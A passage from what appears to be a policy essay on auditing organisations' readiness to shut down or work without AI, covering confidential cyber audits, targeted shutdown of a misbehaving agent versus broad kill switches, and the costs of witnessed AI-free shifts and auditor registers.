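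It is harder to decide how much to keep secret. Published results could help attackers, and companies will hide faults from a witness who might publish them. Lord Birt's proposal for yearly cyber audits is one compromise. Only the organisation's board would see the results, although serious weaknesses would be reported to a regulator in confidence. That protects the details, but Cygnus showed that findings known only to insiders can go unaddressed. Publishing the number of findings that are overdue for action would guard against that.

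An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot objects in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* that a large organisation runs thousands of connected models and services, so stopping them all because one agent misbehaves would do more damage than the agent. He would rather companies know what each agent can access, so they can cut off only the misbehaving one. This is good advice for a single faulty agent, and a witnessed stand-down drill would test whether companies can follow it. But it doesn't help if the authorities can't tell which systems are dangerous, and the damage he expects from a broad shutdown is a reason to test the fallbacks.

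Two outside inspectors who each spend two days on an AI-free shift at $600 a day add $2,400 to the $20,000 that the shift costs in the earlier example. With a 1% yearly chance of a halt, this lengthens the cheapest interval between tests by less than three weeks. The shortage of qualified people will probably matter more than the cost at first. California doesn't have to publish its criteria for independent verifiers until May 2027, or finish the main work on its register of AI auditors until December 2027. Hospitals could start sooner by witnessing each other's AI-free shifts, as long as no two hospitals just trade visits and favourable reports.
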